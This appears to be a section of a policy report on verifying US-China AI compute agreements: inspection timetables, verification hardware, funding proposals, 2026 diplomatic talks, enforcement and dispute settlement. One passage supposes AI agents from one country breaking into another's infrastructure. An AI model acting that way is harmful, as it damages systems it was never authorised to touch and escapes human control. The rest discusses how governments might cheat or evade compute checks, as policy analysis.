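Public research would also help hidden projects. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, discusses an example from the AI Futures Project's scenario in which a Chinese company finds early signs in 2031 that a model could keep learning on the job from small amounts of data. Because research is public, people around the world soon notice and argue about whether to ban the method. The same publicity would greatly help any secret project. The AI Futures Project's main answer is to improve models by adding chips rather than inventing methods because, according to *Additional research for Plan A*, methods spread to hidden projects but computing does not.

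Groups smaller than states could also benefit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that techniques applied after training are often cheap enough for small groups to use on models they have downloaded. Publishing one of these techniques could make dangerous abilities easier to obtain, even if inspectors had found every large data centre. It could also make useful abilities easier to obtain, and the paper takes no position on whether spreading such methods does more good or harm overall.

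In return, people outside the companies could check claims about safety. The critique opposes much of Plan A, partly because of its potential for surveillance, but supports broad public knowledge of how companies train their models. If a company complained that a regulator was punishing it for political reasons, judges could also look at the evidence themselves instead of choosing between the company's experts and the regulator's.

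These gains would come whether or not a hidden project existed, while much of the harm from leaked methods depends on there being one. A government confident that it has found nearly all the chips can therefore publish more. But publishing more could also make a hidden project more likely, because a rival that can read everyone's methods has more reason to start one.

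## Could the system be built soon, and would rival governments accept it?

The options that reveal the fewest secrets are the least developed. Two governments could send inspectors into each other's AI companies as soon as they agreed to, but equipment that checks data centres without exposing secrets is probably at least three years away, and perhaps more than five. As of late November 2026, the United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of incidents, but neither appears to have proposed inspections or verified limits on computing.

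### Four timetables

| Approach | Timetable | Staff | Supply | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection | At once | Many inspectors who understand AI research | Almost no new equipment | None beforehand |
| Devices added to data centres under Plan A | About three years | Engineers, installers and auditors in both countries | Devices for about 99% of the world's AI computing | Prototypes must withstand attack by a government |
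| Verified data centres, as Harack and colleagues propose | A few years, at most about five | A serious technical and political effort | Special hardware, plus one data centre that both sides have checked | Both sides examine the hardware and code |
| New chips with security hardware | Several years of development, then more to replace old chips | Chip designers and factory inspectors | New production lines | Inspectors take apart samples |

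Whole-lab inspection could start first because it uses people instead of new equipment. The policy institute IFP thinks governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably need to carry out large-scale inspections or shut data centres down.

Dave Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. He adds that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection, shielding and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. The scenario has 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, enough to fill about 285 data centres the size of New Carlisle. If crews had two years to equip them all for verification, they would have to finish one data centre every two and a half days.

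Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions about the technology but assume that governments make a serious effort, which has hardly begun. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by Milton, estimates that about 15 engineers work full-time on verification tools and that the world has spent less than £15 million on them. Milton acknowledges that the company he runs, Amodo Design, would benefit from more funding. IFP optimistically counts barely 50 people, who may not all be engineers. A full-sized, five-year programme that began in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2031.

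New chips would take longest because the old ones, which lack the security hardware, would stay in use for years.

These dates matter because leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI could take over all of their companies' research by 2028, according to IFP. If they are right, only inspectors and ordinary legal powers are likely to be ready in time. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could demonstrate their system within months, but building equipment that can withstand a hostile government is much harder.

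### Who would build it?

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. IFP responded with 23 recommendations, several of them about verification. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would set goals, give grants and advise diplomats on what inspectors could check.

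The consortium's first job would be to get hardware to researchers. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, so all the money spent on the field so far would buy only a handful of racks. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. AI and cloud companies would lend or donate the equipment, and the consortium would let engineers use it to test their devices, tamper with them and break them.

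IFP also proposes a contest in which teams, perhaps from companies or national AI institutes, would each get a small cluster and sign mock agreements about how to use it. They would run real training and inference, and could win prizes by cheating without getting caught or by proving that another team had cheated. Most tests so far have covered single parts of a verification system under non-adversarial conditions, so the contest would provide evidence that the field lacks.

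The consortium would then build a fully verifiable data centre to show that the parts work together at an acceptable cost. IFP expects this to take a series of pilot projects. It separately recommends research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and at the National Science Foundation. RAND estimates that a data centre designed to protect model weights from theft would cost $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version, and IFP cites these figures as a rough guide to cost.

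There is no public sign that anyone has funded the consortium, its testbeds or the verifiable data centre. The field has received only modest public funding, for work such as ARIA's study of security hardware and the team that attacks Lucid Computing's equipment. Milton wants Britain's AI Security Institute to start its own verification team. He argues that even £10 million would put Britain in the lead, which suggests the field is small.

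IFP acknowledges that, under American leadership, foreign governments may distrust equipment that US agencies helped to design. It would accept this to save time. But it also wants American intelligence agencies to look for ways to evade the verifiable data centre's checks, and a Chinese official would assume that the agencies had kept the best ones secret. If Chinese engineers joined only at the end, they might want to redesign much of the system, which would use up the time saved.

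### Where Washington and Beijing stand

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments' statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI, and neither passage mentions verification.

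In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet. He also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Outside experts quoted there said much about the channel was still undecided, including what counts as an incident and who would answer calls.

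The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if AI agents from one country broke into another's infrastructure. It is unclear how the accused government would show that it had not ordered the attack. Tamper-proof records of what the agents had run might help, so both governments could have a use for verification even if neither wanted to slow AI down.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency quoted Xi as calling for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). It is unclear from the news reports whether the AI dialogue's November exchange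 took place.

The promise about military decisions, the one specific commitment to come out of the talks, would be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as having "very limited" verifiability today and "limited" verifiability even after five years of serious effort. They give rules on data centres a better rating.

In other ways the two governments are moving away from a joint regime. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). That week, his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Xi has called for more international cooperation on AI, but mostly in the form of open-source models and help for developing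 countries, neither of which would involve letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future, The Straits Times reported. But China and the United States are still talking. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

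### Would either side keep the bargain?

Friedman argues that verification can show that a country has broken an agreement but doesn't give the country a reason to keep it. Better devices raise only *p*, the chance of detection, in the condition for deterrence given earlier, *p* × *C* > *G*. The penalty *C* depends on what the other government is willing to do, and the gain *G* may grow as AI becomes more powerful.

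He also doubts that the two countries could agree on terms. Plan A would give China access to American research and time to catch up, which Washington would probably reject. If the agreement preserved America's lead, Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold China back. Even a Chinese government that took the dangers seriously might prefer weaker AI under its own control. An American president would need legislation and money from Congress, the Senate's consent for a formal treaty, and the cooperation of private companies that could sue.

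Plan A is not confident either. Friedman reports that its contributors individually give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures suggest a 2–8% chance that the agreement comes into force and is still in good shape a decade later.

Inspectors will still know what they have learned if an agreement collapses, even if the two sides remove their devices. A government that thinks an agreement is about as likely to collapse as to last therefore has good reason to prefer methods that reveal little, even if it trusts the other side today.

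For penalties, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country would put data centres where the other could destroy them, for example Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman objects that this could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. A country that depended less on AI might also destroy both sides' data centres simply to gain an advantage.

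Both governments would have more reason to keep the agreement if they feared the same dangers. IFP argues that Chinese companies will eventually face the risks that American companies face now, because methods spread and training gets cheaper. It also argues that an accident in one country could harm the other. These shared risks are a good reason to talk, but the two governments would still have to decide how to divide the burden of slowing down.

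Each side's interest in an agreement also depends on whether it expects to win. The critique argues that China probably won't feel the need for such an intrusive agreement, since it is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in many other industries. One of Plan A's authors conceded in reply that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but said the United States would then have more. An agreement may be easiest to reach while both governments are unsure who is ahead.

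### Who decides what is allowed?

The critique's main objection is that Plan A explains how governments would watch each other's computers but not how they would settle disagreements about what may run on them. In the scenario, when American and Chinese regulators disagree about models that learn on the job, their leaders shout, bargain and threaten until they agree. The critique contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to produce results that do not depend only on which country is stronger.

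Deciding who approves programs would be a practical problem for an approved list from the first week. If both governments had to approve every program, either could delay the other's best model for commercial reasons and call it a safety review. If each approved its own companies' programs, the list would constrain nobody. The rules could approve a program automatically unless the other side gave a specific safety objection within 30 days, but somebody would still have to judge the objection. According to the critique, any procedure that suited one country would tend to be unacceptable to the other, and neither would want to give third countries the deciding vote.

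The Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that transparency and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present, even if governments had to settle each case as it came up. That may be true once an agreement exists, but before signing, a government would want to know how it could lose a dispute.

A narrower agreement would leave fewer disputes to settle. A limit on the number of chips, or a ban on large training runs outside licensed sites, takes less judgement to apply than a list of safe research topics. Friedman suggests adding outside dispute resolution, notice periods for withdrawal, and concessions that either side can reverse.

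### Spies and soldiers

Friedman also warns that both sides would have to trust each other not to use inspections to gather intelligence. IFP's own recommendations show why that is difficult. IFP wants the United States to work with China on verification, but it also wants American intelligence agencies to target Chinese AI executives, lead researchers and company computer systems. These policies are compatible from an American point of view, since someone has to look for hidden data centres, but Chinese officials would expect the inspectors and spies to work together.

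Mutual inspections would expose both countries, so each would risk retaliation if its inspectors spied. That risk would protect the leading country less, because a government that is behind has more to learn from an inspection and less to lose. The leading country therefore has a stronger reason to insist on devices whose output it can check.

Armed forces would want exemptions for similar reasons, and even a small exemption could matter. In the scenario, 1% of the world's AI computing at the start of 2029 is 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the AI Futures Project's median estimate of 1.5 million for China's hidden chips. Inspectors who spent years narrowing down the hidden share would gain little if the treaty let each military keep that much unmonitored.

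Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors could visit a data centre without seeing a military base. The two sides might also agree to let inspectors count the chips at a military data centre and limit the traffic between its racks, but never replay its work. This would make it harder to train a large model there and would keep secret which targets or messages the computers were analysing. However, inspectors would not learn what the approved models were doing, and the traffic limits have the weaknesses described earlier.

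### First steps that give nothing away

Friedman proposes that cooperation start with advance notifications, shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities, limited visits to declared civilian data centres, and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States could relax some export controls in return. Most of these steps would reveal no training methods, and either side could stop without having lost much.

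The two governments could also test the verification devices together before agreeing on any limits. They might run a freely available model on a few racks in a third country, then take turns hiding forbidden work and looking for it. No company's secrets would be in the building. Each side would learn how well the devices work, though it would probably keep its best ways of cheating secret.

Joint AI tests would have a nuclear precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear test explosion at the other country's site. Two years later, both countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests. But the two countries already had a treaty they wanted to check, whereas joint AI tests would come before either side had decided what to limit.

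IFP recommends using the new AI dialogue to discuss which verification technologies each side would accept, and whether the two countries should inspect each other or rely on a third party. Amodo suggests that the two countries agree on a few narrow claims to check while keeping weights, training data and customers' data private. These discussions would not commit either government to slowing down, so they are probably the most the present talks could produce.

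### Starting at home

A government does not need a rival's permission to inspect its own companies. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, because companies fear legal action. An American scheme would reach widely, since the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. Milton thinks AI progress could slow considerably if even one American developer slowed down.

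American companies would worry about losing their lead over Chinese ones. If they stopped improving their models while Chinese companies continued at the same pace, an eight-month lead would disappear in eight months. Companies would not have to stop improving their models for checks on which models run, but reviews would delay new versions and the equipment would cost money.

Companies might accept some checks for their own reasons. IFP suggests that they could use verification to hold each other to safety measures too costly for any one of them to adopt alone, such as leaving dangerous virology data out of training. Each could show its competitors that it had kept its promise without handing over the rest of its data.

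A domestic scheme would also produce information that an international one needs. After a year of replaying records from honest companies, a regulator would know how often checks fail because of faulty hardware. Two rivals would have to agree on that rate before they could distinguish faults from fraud. Britain did something similar before it accepted foreign weapons inspections, according to Milton, holding mock inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without exposing confidential information.

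None of this would prove much to a rival government, which has little reason to trust the other government's regulator. Letting Chinese experts visit one data centre would show them that the method works there, but not what the other data centres are doing.

The United States could make its domestic records more useful to China by sending Beijing daily hash commitments to those records. If the two countries later signed an agreement, Chinese inspectors could check a random sample of records from earlier years against the hashes. The records could still have been false from the start. To rule that out, China would need its own devices on the cables, which the United States would have to allow.
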